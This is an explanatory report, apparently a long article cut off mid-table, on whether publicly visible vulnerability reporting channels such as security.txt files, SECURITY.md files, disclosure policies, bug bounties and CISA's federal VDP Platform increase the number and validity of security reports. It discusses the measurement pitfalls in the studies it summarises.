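# How publicly visible vulnerability reporting channels affect the number and quality of security reports

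## What a reporting channel is and how its effects are measured

A vulnerability is a weakness in a computer system that someone could use to break its security. Many people who find vulnerabilities do not work for the organisation that built the system. They are customers, students, academics, hobbyists, and professionals who search other companies' software for pay. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, counted about 7,200 outside people and teams who received credit for at least one vulnerability in 2024. An outsider usually cannot repair the flaw and has to tell someone who can. A reporting channel is any published way to do so, such as an email address, a web form or a page on a commercial platform.

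Companies and governments try to make these channels easy to find because they expect visible channels to bring in more reports and more reports to make systems safer. Neither effect is guaranteed. Some of the extra reports will be wrong, and the number of reports can rise for reasons unrelated to the channel.

### One report, from discovery to fix

Suppose a student, Ana, buys a bus ticket online and notices that the web address of her receipt ends in a number. She adds one to the number and sees a stranger's receipt, with a name and home address. Ana is a finder, someone who discovers a vulnerability. CERT/CC, a group at Carnegie Mellon University, has handled reports of vulnerabilities since 1988. Its handbook, *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, distinguishes the finder from the reporter, who notifies the people responsible, but the two are often the same person.

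The bus company licenses its ticket software from a small firm that also supplies other bus companies. That firm is the vendor, which is responsible for fixing the flaw, and the bus companies are deployers, which will have to install the fix. Ana doesn't know this because she can see only the bus company's logo. After some searching, she finds the vendor's security page and sends a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it, and a screenshot with the stranger's details blacked out.

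The vendor's staff now triage incoming reports by checking them, discarding the invalid and duplicate ones, and ranking the rest. For example, GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, a page in the software company's staff handbook, describes how an engineer tests whether the problem is real and decides whether it is out of scope, an intended feature or a repeat of an earlier report. If the report passes these checks, the engineer calculates a severity score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard scale that runs up to 10, and opens an internal ticket with a due date. Many reports fail triage for mundane reasons. CERT/CC notes that some give too little detail for anyone to reproduce the problem.

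Ana's report turns out to be correct. The developers change the program so that it checks who is asking for a receipt, and Ana confirms that the trick no longer works. If the vendor had never replied, or if four other firms' products had contained the same faulty component, she could have gone to a coordinator, a third party that contacts the vendors and helps them agree on what to do and when. Finally, the vendor publishes an advisory, a public notice that describes the flaw and the fix. It often includes a CVE identifier, the flaw's number in the international catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities. Receipts remain exposed at any bus company that has not installed the update.

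Coordinated vulnerability disclosure means telling the vendor privately and publishing only after a fix or an agreed deadline, for which CERT/CC gives 45 to 90 days as the normal range. It came out of a dispute over whether finders should report privately or publish everything. Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, argued for private reporting in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001). He blamed published exploit instructions for worms such as Code Red and Nimda, some of which reused the published code down to the file names. The security writer Bruce Schneier replied in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007) that vendors had ignored private reports, and sometimes threatened the people who sent them, until finders began to publish everything. His view of vendors has some support. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An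 Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, estimated that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Schneier accepted private reporting as a working practice, but only as long as finders could still threaten to publish. Reporting channels make private reporting practical by giving finders somewhere to contact the vendor before they publish.

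### Address, policy, bounty, coordinator

If a company publishes only a contact address, Ana knows where to write but not whether she may check if other pages leak too, or whether the company will answer through its lawyers. A vulnerability disclosure policy (VDP) is a public document that explains what testing is allowed and how the company will treat people who report flaws, usually without offering money. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, a September 2020 order from the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, required federal agencies to provide both a contact and a policy. Within 30 days, each agency had to name a monitored security contact for every .gov domain it had registered. Within 180 days, it had to publish a policy that listed the systems in scope and the permitted kinds of testing, and promised not to pursue legal action over good-faith research.

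A bug bounty pays for valid reports. CISA did not require bounties. It noted that payment may attract people who would not otherwise look for flaws, but may also bring more low-quality submissions. Many vendors run bounties through a platform such as HackerOne, which hosts the programme's page and can do the first round of triage.

A coordinating body receives reports about other organisations' products. CERT/CC is the oldest large example, and *Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (Sridhar, Householder and colleagues, 2021) traces 434,000 emails and about 46,700 cases through it from 1993 onwards. CERT/CC does not take every case. It gives priority to flaws that affect several vendors, safety or critical infrastructure, and to industries that are new to vulnerability disclosure. It coordinated 5.8% of the vulnerabilities that entered the US national vulnerability database in 2012 and 0.2%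 of those in 2019, so someone who finds an ordinary flaw in a single website cannot count on its help.

These routes overlap, so "the effect of a channel" is ambiguous. A vendor that replaces a hidden address with a prominent policy changes its visibility, legal terms and scope at the same time.

### Counting reports

Let N be the number of reports a vendor receives in a given period and V the number of those that are valid. The valid share is V/N. When the channel changes, the marginal valid share is the change in V divided by the change in N, or (V₁ − V₀)/(N₁ − N₀), where the subscripts 0 and 1 denote the periods before and after the change.

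In a hypothetical example, a vendor moves its security page from the back of a PDF manual to a link on its home page.

| | Quarter before | Quarter after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports received (N) | 40 | 120 | +80 |
| Valid reports (V) | 20 | 36 | +16 |
| Invalid reports (N − V) | 20 | 84 | +64 |
| Valid share (V/N) | 50% | 30% | −20 points |

The marginal valid share is 16/80, or 20%. The vendor's head of security can say that the new link brought in 16 more valid reports. The engineer who does the triage can say that the inbox has got worse, because seven reports in ten are now useless where it used to be five. Both are right, and the arithmetic shows why. The new valid share is an average of the old share and the marginal one, weighted by how many reports each accounts for:

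V₁/N₁ = (N₀/N₁) × (V₀/N₀) + ((N₁ − N₀)/N₁) × marginal valid share

In this example, the overall valid share is one third of 50% plus two thirds of 20%, or 30%. When N grows, V rises if the marginal share is above zero, and the valid share falls if the marginal share is below the old average. Any marginal share between 0 and 50% would therefore have produced more valid reports and a lower valid share. The marginal share seems likely to fall within this wide range, because people who found the address in a PDF manual were probably more determined than those who came later.

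A falling valid share therefore does not prove that a visible channel was a mistake. Each additional valid report came with four additional invalid ones, and whether that is worthwhile for this vendor depends on what triage costs and what the valid reports were about. The same ratio, applied to lost reports instead of added ones, can help judge a filter. If the vendor now requires a working demonstration with every report, and N drops from 120 to 70 while V drops from 36 to 34, then only 2 of the 50 lost reports, or 4%, would have been valid.

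V gives a trivial flaw the same weight as a disastrous one, so a useful count breaks reports down by severity. Even that may be too coarse, because a moderate flaw in a login system can matter more than a critical one in a forgotten demo site. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), which studied Google's bug bounty from the inside, reports that reviewers grade the severity of the attack and separately assign a tier to the part of Google's systems it affects.

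The valid share also depends on how the vendor counts duplicates. Suppose 12 of the 84 invalid reports in the table described real flaws that someone else had reported first. If the vendor counts them as valid, its valid share is 40% instead of 30%. The higher figure is a better measure of the finders' competence, while the lower one is a better measure of how much the vendor learned. Duplicates are also informative because an attacker could find a flaw that two strangers found independently. Counting reports also gives different results from counting bugs. Wang and colleagues explain that at Google one report can lead to several bugs in different products, and most reports lead to none, so they count distinct bugs instead of reports.

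HackerOne's *Response Target Metrics* defines time to triage as the number of business days from submission until the report enters the "triaged" state. The clock stops while the vendor waits for an answer from the finder. Some reports are closed without being triaged, and reopening a report does not change its recorded time. An average of completed cases leaves out reports still waiting in the queue, so a vendor with a large backlog can look quick. CISA asked agencies for the median time to validate a report and the number of reports older than 90 days. The second figure would expose a backlog.

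### Where the counts mislead

The number of reported vulnerabilities depends on how hard people search as well as on how many exist. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access to a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in code. Mosk found that these firms' published vulnerabilities more than doubled relative to those of Chinese and Russian technology firms without access. The increase over those few weeks came from harder searching rather than worse software. Changes in record-keeping can affect the data just as much. A typical CERT/CC case took about 50 emails in the 1990s and fewer than 5 in 2008. Sridhar and colleagues trace the drop to a policy, adopted after the CVE catalogue began, of sending at least one email about every entry in it. Public catalogues also omit some reports. For a few months of 2023, *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures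 in Open-Source Software* (2025) lists at least 85 reports on huntr, a bounty platform for open-source projects, that had no CVE identifier.

A vendor's records omit findings that nobody reports, so a vendor that nobody can reach will have no reports on record. CISA describes people who cannot find an authorised contact and decide that reporting is not worth the effort, and others who stay silent because they fear legal action. Researchers can measure part of this missing data by reporting vulnerabilities themselves and tracking the responses. In *The Tragedy of Convenience* (2026), a study of private data exposed through links in text messages, researchers sent 150 reports, received 18 replies and saw 7 fixes. They listed another 27 domains as unreachable.

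Recipients decide whether a report is valid, and they don't all judge alike. HackerOne's *Report States* includes a category called "informative", for reports that are true but require no action, perhaps because the vendor has decided to accept the risk. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) counts these as invalid, but someone studying whether finders tell the truth would not. The paper also compares 259 pairs of HackerOne reports that had nearly the same content but received different verdicts. The finder with the higher reputation on the platform got the better verdict in about 60% of the pairs, and the finder with the lower reputation did in about 25%. This suggests that reputation influences verdicts but doesn't prove it, because the same technique can be dangerous on one website and harmless on another, and because finders gain reputation points from each resolved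 report. Recipients can also mistake a genuine report for a fake. *The Tragedy of Convenience* describes a provider that had received so many scam bug reports that its staff dismissed a genuine one, which included a video demonstration, as another scam.

In that HackerOne dataset, 86% of reports are valid, but it contains only reports that finders and vendors chose to make public, so the figure isn't a reliable guide to what is normal for a bounty.

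The hardest problem in measuring these effects is that vendors who publish channels differ in other ways from those who don't. In *Your Vulnerability Disclosure Is Important To Us* (2023), researchers reported a real flaw to Dutch municipalities and then used freedom-of-information requests to ask for their disclosure policies. Half of 88 municipalities had one, and among those without, over 70% of the reports went unsolved. A policy may help get flaws fixed, or a municipality with a competent security officer may write a policy and fix flaws, but would fix them even without the policy. In several cases the request prompted the municipality to write a policy, which is a risk of this method. Reports can also lead to the creation of channels. *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software* found that 76.5% of the projects with bounty reports had a reporting policy, against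 52.7% of the projects with published security advisories. The policies may have drawn the bounty reports, but a maintainer who keeps getting reports also has a good reason to write a policy.

### What a convincing test would look like

A randomized experiment would address most of these problems. Researchers could recruit two hundred vendors that have the same policy posted where few people will see it, then randomly choose half to link to it from their home pages while the others wait a year. Random assignment would make the two groups similar on average, and the identical wording would mean that only visibility changes. The researchers would have to count all reports, starting before the experiment and including those that arrive through customer support. Otherwise, a channel that only diverts reports from the help desk to a new inbox would appear to increase reporting. A single outside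 panel should judge the validity of all reports by the same rule, without seeing the finders' names. The experiment should also run well past the first weeks, when people may report flaws they have known about for years.

Without a lottery, the usual substitute is to compare changes:

effect = (V₁ − V₀ for vendors that changed) − (V₁ − V₀ for vendors that did not)

This comparison works if the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. Wang and colleagues studied a suitable case, although it concerned money rather than visibility. In July 2024 Google raised the rewards in one programme by up to 200% and left two others unchanged. The first programme then received about 13 more bugs a month, a rise of 37%, and a simple comparison of averages suggests this was unlikely to be chance (p = 0.007). But when they fitted a trend to each side of the change and measured the jump between the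 two, they estimated an increase of 10 bugs, with a 95% confidence interval from −8 to 28. They concluded that they had no definitive evidence of a causal effect on the total. They also ended their main data at the end of 2024, partly because AI tools for bug reports spread in 2025. Any before-and-after comparison that runs across 2025 or 2026 has to account for those tools.

Comparison groups can also fail because finders move between vendors. Mosk followed outside researchers who had worked only on the code of the firms with the new AI model. After the launch, they reported 57% fewer vulnerabilities in those firms' products and about two and a half times as many in other vendors'. A visible channel could have the opposite effect and draw finders in from other vendors. If one vendor gains 16 valid reports and the comparison vendor loses 10 because finders switched, the formula gives an effect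 of 26, although the two vendors together gained only 6.

A government mandate reduces the selection problem. CISA's directive required agencies to publish policies, so those that did were no longer only the ones most willing to. But a common deadline leaves no agencies without the requirement to serve as a comparison group. The policies also introduced a promise not to pursue legal action over good-faith research and a list of systems open to testing, along with the published reporting channel, so a rise in reports could not be attributed to any one of these changes.

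## How people who find a flaw learn where to report it

Ana, the student who can see strangers' bus receipts, needs somewhere to send her report. The bus company's website has a form for lost property and a phone number for complaints, but neither looks right for a data leak. Experienced finders check for a text file that many sites keep at a standard address, search for a policy page, open the code repository if the software is open source, and consult public directories. If these fail, they can guess an email address or ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC.

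### A text file at a fixed address

An old internet convention reserves the address security@, followed by the organisation's domain, for mail about security. It gives the finder a single mailbox, which may not exist, and no idea of what will happen next. Foudil and Shafranovich (2022), in *A File Format to Aid in Security Vulnerability Disclosure*, described a fuller alternative, a small text file called security.txt that every website would keep in the same place. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, published the document in April 2022 under the number by which most people know it, *RFC 9116*. To look for the file, Ana types the site's domain followed by /.well-known/security.txt. A complete one for a fictional ticket-software vendor could read:

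```
# Security contact for Farebox Software
Contact: mailto:security@farebox.example
Contact: https://farebox.example/report-a-flaw
Contact: tel:+1-201-555-0142
Expires: 2027-06-30T22:00:00Z
Encryption: https://farebox.example/pgp-key.txt
Policy: https://farebox.example/disclosure-policy
Acknowledgments: https://farebox.example/thanks
Preferred-Languages: en, de
Canonical: https://farebox.example/.well-known/security.txt
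Hiring: https://farebox.example/jobs
```

The line that starts with # is a comment. Only two of the eight fields are compulsory.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Contact (required) | An email address, web page or phone number for reports. A vendor that gives several puts its favourite first. |
| Expires (required) | The date after which finders should stop relying on the file, ideally less than a year away. |
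| Encryption | A link to the key with which a finder can encrypt the report. The key itself must not appear here. |
| Policy | A link to the vulnerability disclosure policy. |
| Acknowledgments | A link to a page that thanks earlier finders. |
| Preferred-Languages | The languages in which the vendor would like to receive reports, in no particular order. Without this field, finders may assume English. |
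| Canonical | The file's official address, so that a finder can check that a copy belongs where it turned up. |
| Hiring | A link to the vendor's security jobs. |

The expiry date is useful because a contact address can stop working without anyone at the vendor noticing. The employee who read the mailbox may leave, or the company may give up a domain and a stranger may register it. Reports are then lost or, worse, reach someone who could exploit them. Foudil and Shafranovich warn that a stale file may be worse than no file. If the date is less than a year away, somebody has to open the file regularly and can check that the address still works.

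Each file covers only the domain that hosts it, not that domain's subdomains, although a vendor may extend its file to cover its products. A file on the bus company's site would therefore direct Ana to the bus company, whose staff would have to pass her report to the software vendor.

A security.txt file doesn't give anyone permission to test the site, but Foudil and Shafranovich expected some finders to take it as permission, and thought this could lead to more testing. They also expected more spam and more raw output from automatic scanners. So the file could raise the number of reports both by helping people who have already found a flaw and by encouraging others to start looking, but some of the extra reports would be worthless.

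### How many sites have one

Some large technology companies adopted the security.txt format years before it was final. Poteat and Li (2021), in *Who You Gonna Call?*, checked the 100,000 most popular websites roughly once a week from January 2020 to April 2021. Between 11% and 16% of the top 100 had a security.txt file, but only about 1% of the full 100,000 did. Findlay and Abdou (2022), in *Characterizing the Adoption of Security.txt Files And their Applications to Vulnerability Notification*, searched a million sites in December 2021 and found a valid file on 4,864 (0.49%). The website-monitoring company URIports, in *Follow-Up on Security.txt Adoption* (2025), counted 12,510 files among the top million domains (about 1.3%), up from 6,816 in April 2024. Rates vary by industry. *The Coverage Gap* (2026), a study of disclosure rules for critical infrastructure in Chile, summarizes earlier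 counts outside the technology sector as ranging from low single-digit to low double-digit percentages.

Some sites have a security.txt file that gives no usable contact. Findlay and Abdou found 900 files with no contact and another 56 that listed security@example.com, the placeholder from the format's instructions. Other errors would cause more trouble for software than for people. Poteat and Li found no Contact field on about 7% of the sites that had the file, but nearly all of these linked to a disclosure platform under an unofficial field name, which a human reader would understand. Amazon's file failed Findlay and Abdou's check because it contained a web address with no field name in front, though a person could still have followed the address.

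The expiry date is the part of security.txt that sites handle worst. Poteat and Li found one on 1.7% of sites with the file, though the requirement was new at the time and many of the files predated it. By 2025 the requirement was no longer new, but URIports still found that 45% of files had no expiry date and another 13% had expired. Only 44% fully met the standard. Some vendors comply by setting a date too distant to be useful, and Findlay and Abdou found files that expire in 2099 and 2222.

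In *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities*, Neef, Schlunke and Hennig (2026) looked for vulnerability reporting channels at the 40 companies in the DAX, Germany's main share index, in spring 2023 and again in January 2025. They checked for a security.txt file, then browsed each company's site and searched the web for its name plus "vulnerability disclosure", much as a patient person trying to report a flaw would.

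| DAX companies with | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A security.txt file | 10 | 35 |
| A disclosure programme | 19 | 29 |
| At least one of the two | 20 | 37 |

New European cybersecurity laws were on their way during those two years, and two of the companies named legal compliance as a benefit of a programme. One had put up a security.txt file as a stopgap while it worked out the rest of its process. The researchers had also written to all 40 companies in 2023 to ask about their disclosure programmes, and they accept that their letters may have prompted some of the change.

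None of these researchers measured how many reports a channel brings in. They counted files and policy pages, so a rise from 20 companies to 37 means that 17 more companies offered a place to report flaws, but we can't tell from it whether anyone reported one. Neef and colleagues also asked companies about the reports they received, but only eight answered the questionnaire and fewer gave figures. Two had received between 11 and 100 reports in the past year, and the highest answer was up to 1,000. Three companies put their share of valid reports at 80–100%, one at 60–80% and one at 20–40%. There are no comparable figures from before the channels opened, and companies that are happy with their programmes may have been more likely to reply.

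Poteat and Li found weak evidence of the drawbacks. Of the sites that had the file at some point in their study, 5.2% later removed it while staying online, and a few wrote their addresses as "security [at] example dot org" to hide them from spam programs that collect addresses. Poteat and Li suspect that some sites had received junk, but they didn't ask the owners, and a site that lost its file in a redesign would look the same.

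### Files and buttons in open-source projects

If Ana's flaw were in an open-source program, she would look in its code repository. In May 2019, GitHub, which hosts many such projects, introduced a standard place for security instructions, a file named SECURITY.md that a project's maintainers can add. GitHub's template prompts them to list the versions that still receive security fixes and to explain how to report a vulnerability. Maintainers can also switch on a private reporting button, which opens a draft advisory that they can read but the public can't. Both are alternatives to the project's issue tracker, a public list of bugs and requests where an attacker could read about a flaw before anyone has fixed it.

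*On Categorizing Open Source Software Security Vulnerability Reporting Mechanisms on GitHub* (Kancharoendee, Phichitphanphong and colleagues, 2025) covers the security policies of 302 Python projects. About 41% asked for reports by email, 22% sent the finder to another site such as a bounty platform, 13% used GitHub's private advisories, and 21% offered more than one route. Another 3% gave no way to report a flaw. Three projects told finders to use the public tracker.

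People don't always follow these instructions. The same researchers counted 787 security-related issues in the public trackers of 58 projects that had already named a private route for reports. That count probably overstates how many flaws were exposed, because they selected issues by labels containing words such as "security" or "risk", and the example they print is titled like a feature request. People with no formal tie to the project opened 44% of the issues, and members, collaborators and past contributors opened nearly all the rest. Some of them may have judged the matter safe to discuss in public.

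Many projects have no SECURITY.md file telling people where to report a flaw. Kanaji, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Security-Policy Related Issues in Open Source Projects*, sampled 711 closed GitHub issues that mentioned SECURITY.md. They excluded 190 that were unrelated to the policy itself. Of the remaining 521, 414 (79.5%) asked the project to add the file or pointed out that it was missing. This is a share of issues, not of projects, since a project that already has a policy gives nobody a reason to ask for one. The bounty platform huntr was the source of 250 of the 414 requests. Without them, the share would be 164 out of 271, or about 61%.

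Many of huntr's requests for a security contact were probably made on behalf of a finder who didn't know whom to contact, since a bounty platform has little reason to ask a project for one unless one of its users has something to report. These requests came from people persistent enough to ask in public and wait. Half of all the issues about the file closed within a week, but the mean time to close was 81 days, so some finders would have waited for months.

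Adding a second way to report vulnerabilities can leave people unsure which to use. Kanaji and colleagues found five issues from people who didn't know how to report a vulnerability, and some users pointed out that the project had both a SECURITY.md file and GitHub's button but didn't say which it preferred. A sentence in SECURITY.md stating the preference would fix this.

### When the finder has to guess

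Public directories list reporting channels that people who find a flaw might otherwise miss. On its page *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards & Tools*, the nonprofit disclose.io offers a searchable list of disclosure programmes and bounties, and a tool that looks up the security contact for a website or other asset. It also offers a generator that writes a policy and a security.txt file for organisations that have neither. A directory can only list channels that an organisation has published or a volunteer has found, so it helps when a channel exists but is hard to find.

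When a service has no reporting channel, people who find a flaw have to look for another way to report it. *The Tragedy of Convenience*, the study of text-message links, describes 165 services for which the researchers used any public contact they could find. They tried email first, then phone numbers and web forms. In one case they spent about 15 minutes on the phone explaining the flaw to a representative and then to a manager, who promised to follow up and never did. One service did have a detailed disclosure form, but its encryption key had expired nearly three years earlier.

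The most thorough test of these fallbacks is a controlled experiment by Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues (2018), *Didn't You Hear Me?*. In early 2017 they scanned the million most popular websites for two easily detected problems: an outdated version of the WordPress publishing system with known holes, and an exposed Git directory, which can let a stranger download a site's source code and any passwords in it. They randomly assigned more than 24,000 affected sites either to one of six styles of email or to a control group that got no email. For each notified site, they wrote to security@, abuse@, webmaster@ and info@, and to any address in WHOIS, the public register of domain owners. The emails contained a link to a full report or, in one version, an offer to send it.

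After six weeks, about 24% of the notified sites with an exposed Git directory had fixed the problem, against 13% of the control group. For WordPress sites the figures were about 17% and 14%, and only one style of email produced a statistically significant improvement. Most of the failed notifications in the Git group were never read. Only 9–13% of owners opened the report, but at least 72% of those who opened it fixed the flaw.

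The security@ address, which is meant for security reports, did worst. In the first round, 85% of messages to security@ bounced, compared with 62% for info@. Stock and colleagues could track whether emails were opened in one of their groups. Among the Git sites in that group, someone opened the message to security@ at 1.7% of sites, compared with 8.7% for info@ and 16.4% for the WHOIS address. Poteat and Li note that European privacy law has since removed most useful contact details from WHOIS, so finders can no longer count on it either.

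Stock and colleagues then took a random sample of the sites that had not reacted to the emails and tried to contact them manually. They randomly assigned each site one contact route and dropped the site if its owner had published no contact of that type, which left 364 sites. The table shows their combined results for the two flaws.

| Route | Sites contacted | Reports viewed | Fixed after viewing |
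|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 46 | 8 (17%) | 4 |
| Letter | 67 | 10 (15%) | 6 |
| Social media | 91 | 12 (13%) | 4 |
| Web form | 69 | 8 (12%) | 5 |
| Email address listed on the site | 91 | 0 | 0 |

The zero for email is weak evidence against it, because these owners had already ignored several emails or their spam filters had caught them. When the researchers later surveyed the people they had notified, 115 respondents named the email address on their site as a good way to reach them. The other four routes had results too similar, and covered too few sites, to rank. All four required a lot of manual work, which took about 60 hours and led to 19 fixes. Of the 67 letters sent, 18 came back undelivered. Twitter did not let the researchers privately message accounts that didn't follow them, so on social media they had to ask owners publicly to get in touch about a problem, which could also alert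 an attacker.

The experiment can't show what publishing a security contact achieves, because it did not compare sites that had one with sites that had none. The DAX study allows a small comparison between published and guessed addresses. When Neef and colleagues sent their 2023 questionnaire to security teams, they had a published address for ten companies and guessed security@ for another 26. Four of the published addresses produced a completed questionnaire, and none of the guessed ones did. Security teams may treat a questionnaire differently from a vulnerability report, and companies that publish a security address may be more open to outsiders anyway. But twelve of the 26 guessed addresses bounced before anyone could decide whether to answer, even though these are some of the largest companies in Germany.

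A finder who gives up before writing to anyone leaves no record, unlike one whose email bounces. Foudil and Shafranovich cite unreported vulnerabilities as the reason for creating security.txt, but they do not estimate how many there are. Estimating that number would require asking finders what they have left unreported. A survey run by a bounty platform would be weak evidence, since the platform sells reporting channels and its users have already found a way to report.

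### Whether projects with a policy receive more reports

Researchers can also compare many projects at one moment to see whether those with a policy have more reported vulnerabilities. Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, did this for 2,422 open-source JavaScript and Python packages. They used the OpenSSF Scorecard, an automatic tool that scores a project from 0 to 10 on each of a list of security practices, including having a SECURITY.md file. They then tried to predict how many vulnerabilities outsiders had reported in each package.

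A security policy was among the most useful predictors of vulnerability counts in all four of the paper's models, and the most useful in two. But the models explained at most 12% of the variation in those counts, and the rankings don't show whether packages with a policy had more reports or fewer. The paper gives the direction of the relationship only for the overall score, which combines all the practices. Each additional point was associated with about half a vulnerability more, and the score explained 4% of the variation.

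Zahan and colleagues found that safer practices went with more vulnerabilities, not fewer as they had expected. One explanation is that flaws in the safer packages are more likely to be reported. If two packages have the same number of flaws but only one has a clear reporting channel, more of that package's flaws will end up in the public databases.

Popularity could also explain why packages with a security policy have more reported vulnerabilities. Popular packages attract more people who look for flaws, and they also tend to have maintainers with the time to write a policy. Suppose that 100 popular packages have 10 reported vulnerabilities each, 100 obscure ones have 2 each, and a policy makes no difference to either number. If 80 of the popular packages and 20 of the obscure ones have a policy, then packages with a policy average (80 × 10 + 20 × 2)/100 = 8.4 reports, more than double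 the (20 × 10 + 80 × 2)/100 = 3.6 for packages without one.

Zahan and colleagues point to popularity as a possible explanation but did not control for it. The packages in their data had 72 million downloads on average. Other research confirms that projects with a policy differ in ways that have little to do with reporting. *Exploring the SECURITY.md in the Dependency Chain* (Termphaiboon, Kula and colleagues, 2025) compared 460 Python projects and found that those with a policy relied directly on about six other packages on average, compared with about four for the rest. Kancharoendee and colleagues found that projects with a policy were also much more actively maintained. Both explanations could be true, and a correlation alone can't show how much each contributes.

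The sample could also understate any effect of a missing reporting channel, because Zahan and colleagues included only packages with at least one known vulnerability. This excludes packages whose flaws nobody could report, where a missing channel should matter most.

The Scorecard also gives projects a lower score for known vulnerabilities they have not fixed. Kancharoendee and colleagues found that projects with a policy scored 7.45 on this measure and those without scored 7.43. The measure can't detect a change in reporting, because a project that receives twice as many reports and fixes them promptly would score the same as one that receives few.

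All of these comparisons have a timing problem, because vulnerabilities build up in the databases over years, while the Scorecard data are a snapshot. A project that added a policy last month, after a decade of reports, counts as having both a policy and a long list of vulnerabilities. Comparing projects before and after they added a policy would avoid this problem. GitHub dates every change to a repository, so researchers could easily see when each project added its policy file. The number of reports is harder to get, because private reports that turned out to be wrong never reach a public database.

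## What happened when US agencies made their channels easier to find

In September 2020, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 20-01, which told almost every US civilian federal agency to publish a policy explaining where to send vulnerability reports, at /vulnerability-disclosure-policy on its main website. In July 2021, CISA also opened the VDP Platform, a shared website that showed these policies to many people who look for security flaws. Most agencies seem to have published a policy before they joined the platform, so their figures come closer to a test of visibility than the surveys of security.txt and SECURITY.md files do.

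### A policy for every agency

CISA worried about finders who could not locate a contact, and also about those who reported a flaw, got no useful answer and published it to force a fix. So besides a contact address, it required each agency's policy to state when a finder could expect an acknowledgement. Agencies also had to accept anonymous reports and could not restrict testing to US citizens or people they had vetted. The order exempted national security systems and some military and intelligence systems (the Pentagon has its own programme).

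By 1 March 2021, agencies needed a public policy that covered at least one live system. From June 2021 they had to add at least one more system every 90 days, and by 2 September 2022 the policy had to cover all their internet-accessible systems, including any put online by accident. After the first nine months, agencies also had to send CISA ten figures every quarter through CyberScope, a government reporting system, including the number of reports and the number of valid ones. CISA explained "valid" only by example, such as in scope and not a false alarm.

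Duo's *Majority of U.S. Government Agencies Have Launched VDPs* reports that just after the March deadline, a CISA spokesperson said most civilian agencies had published a policy, including over 90% of the cabinet-level ones. However, *vdp in fceb*, a public list of the policies' addresses, warns that a listed policy does not necessarily meet the directive.

Katie Moussouris, who started Microsoft's first bug bounty, told Duo she feared agencies were publishing policies before they could handle the reports. The State Department had opened all its public systems to testing at once. If someone found a flaw in a popular open-source component, she said, the department might receive a separate report for every system that used it.

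### The shared platform

CISA (2020) planned to open the platform in early 2021, when agencies' policies were also due. The platform didn't open until July, so for several months most agencies had a public policy but no platform. This gap makes it possible to separate the effect of publishing a policy from the effect of listing it on the platform, which the original schedule would have prevented.

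Bugcrowd, a commercial bounty platform, and EnDyna, a government contractor, run the service for CISA. CISA (2021) described it as a single website where agencies list the systems that outsiders may test, and named the departments of Homeland Security, Labor and the Interior among the first to join. Someone who finds a flaw picks an agency from the list and fills in a form. The contractors' triage staff discard spam, check whether the flaw looks real and give it a priority. The agency then rechecks the remaining reports and fixes what needs fixing. CISA pays for the service, so agencies join for free.

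The dates suggest that most agencies published first and joined later, but they don't prove it for each one. Duo's article gives figures without naming agencies, and some of the 40 agency programmes that had joined by the end of 2022 may have published late. The Labor Department clearly published first, because its staff told CISA that their policy "hardly received any" attention from researchers before they joined. CISA could check the rest by comparing the issue date that the directive requires on every policy with the date each agency joined.

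### From 3 reports a quarter to 70

CISA's *Annual Report 2022 Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Platform* (2023) gives the average numbers of reports and valid reports per agency for the quarter before agencies joined the platform and the quarter after. The other figures in this table are calculated from these averages.

| Average per agency | Quarter before | Quarter after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
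| Reports received (N) | 3 | 70 | +67 |
| Valid reports (V) | 1 | 16 | +15 |
| Invalid reports (N − V) | 2 | 54 | +52 |
| Valid share (V/N) | 33% | 23% | −10 points |

The marginal valid share is 15/67, or about 22%. Each additional valid report came with roughly three and a half additional invalid ones, close to the four for the invented vendor with the new home-page link. CISA rounded its averages to whole numbers, which can change the marginal share by only about two percentage points.

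The fall in the overall valid share is much less certain. The averages are rounded to whole numbers, so 1 valid report out of 3 could mean a share anywhere from 14% to 60%. The share may have dropped steeply or risen slightly when agencies joined.

CISA's chart also has a confusing heading, which describes a comparison of "onboarded" and "not onboarded" agencies, while the text beside the numbers describes the quarters before and after joining. If the heading were right, the 3 and the 70 would belong to different agencies, and the gap could simply mean that large departments joined and small commissions did not. The text is probably right, because it describes the before-and-after comparison twice, once for all reports and once for valid ones.

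A footnote to the chart lists both CyberScope and the platform as data sources. The "before" figures presumably come from the agencies' own returns, since the platform would have had no data on an agency that had not joined. Agencies had to send those returns only from June 2021 at the earliest, so the first agencies to join had barely started counting. The platform logs every submission automatically, whereas an employee who adds up emails at the end of a quarter can miss some. But even if agencies had missed half their reports, the true rise would have been from 6 to 70, so undercounting can explain only a small part of the increase.

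The people who decided which reports were valid may also have changed. Before an agency joined, its own staff decided. Afterwards, the contractors' triage staff screened reports first and passed on only those that were valid and unique. An agency that had previously counted two reports of one flaw as two valid reports would now count one, which would make the rise in valid reports look smaller than it was.

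Other events in the same period could have raised the numbers even without the platform. Agencies were adding systems to their policies every 90 days, and one that joined the platform in the summer of 2022 might have added all its remaining systems in the following quarter. In December 2021, finders everywhere began to look for a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging software library. CISA did not publish a comparison, for the same quarters, with agencies that had not yet joined. It had the data for one, because agencies joined at different times and all had to send it quarterly counts.

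### More reports and a lower valid share in 2023

Greig's news article *CISA*, about the agency's second annual report, gives 7,058 submissions for 2023, of which 1,094 were valid. The next table compares that year's totals with those in the first report, which run from the opening in July 2021 to the end of 2022. The last column shows the increases published with the second report, as Bugcrowd and Cybersecurity Dive reported them.

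| | July 2021 to December 2022 | 2023 | Change between the totals | Published increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 4,091 | 7,058 | +73% | 132% |
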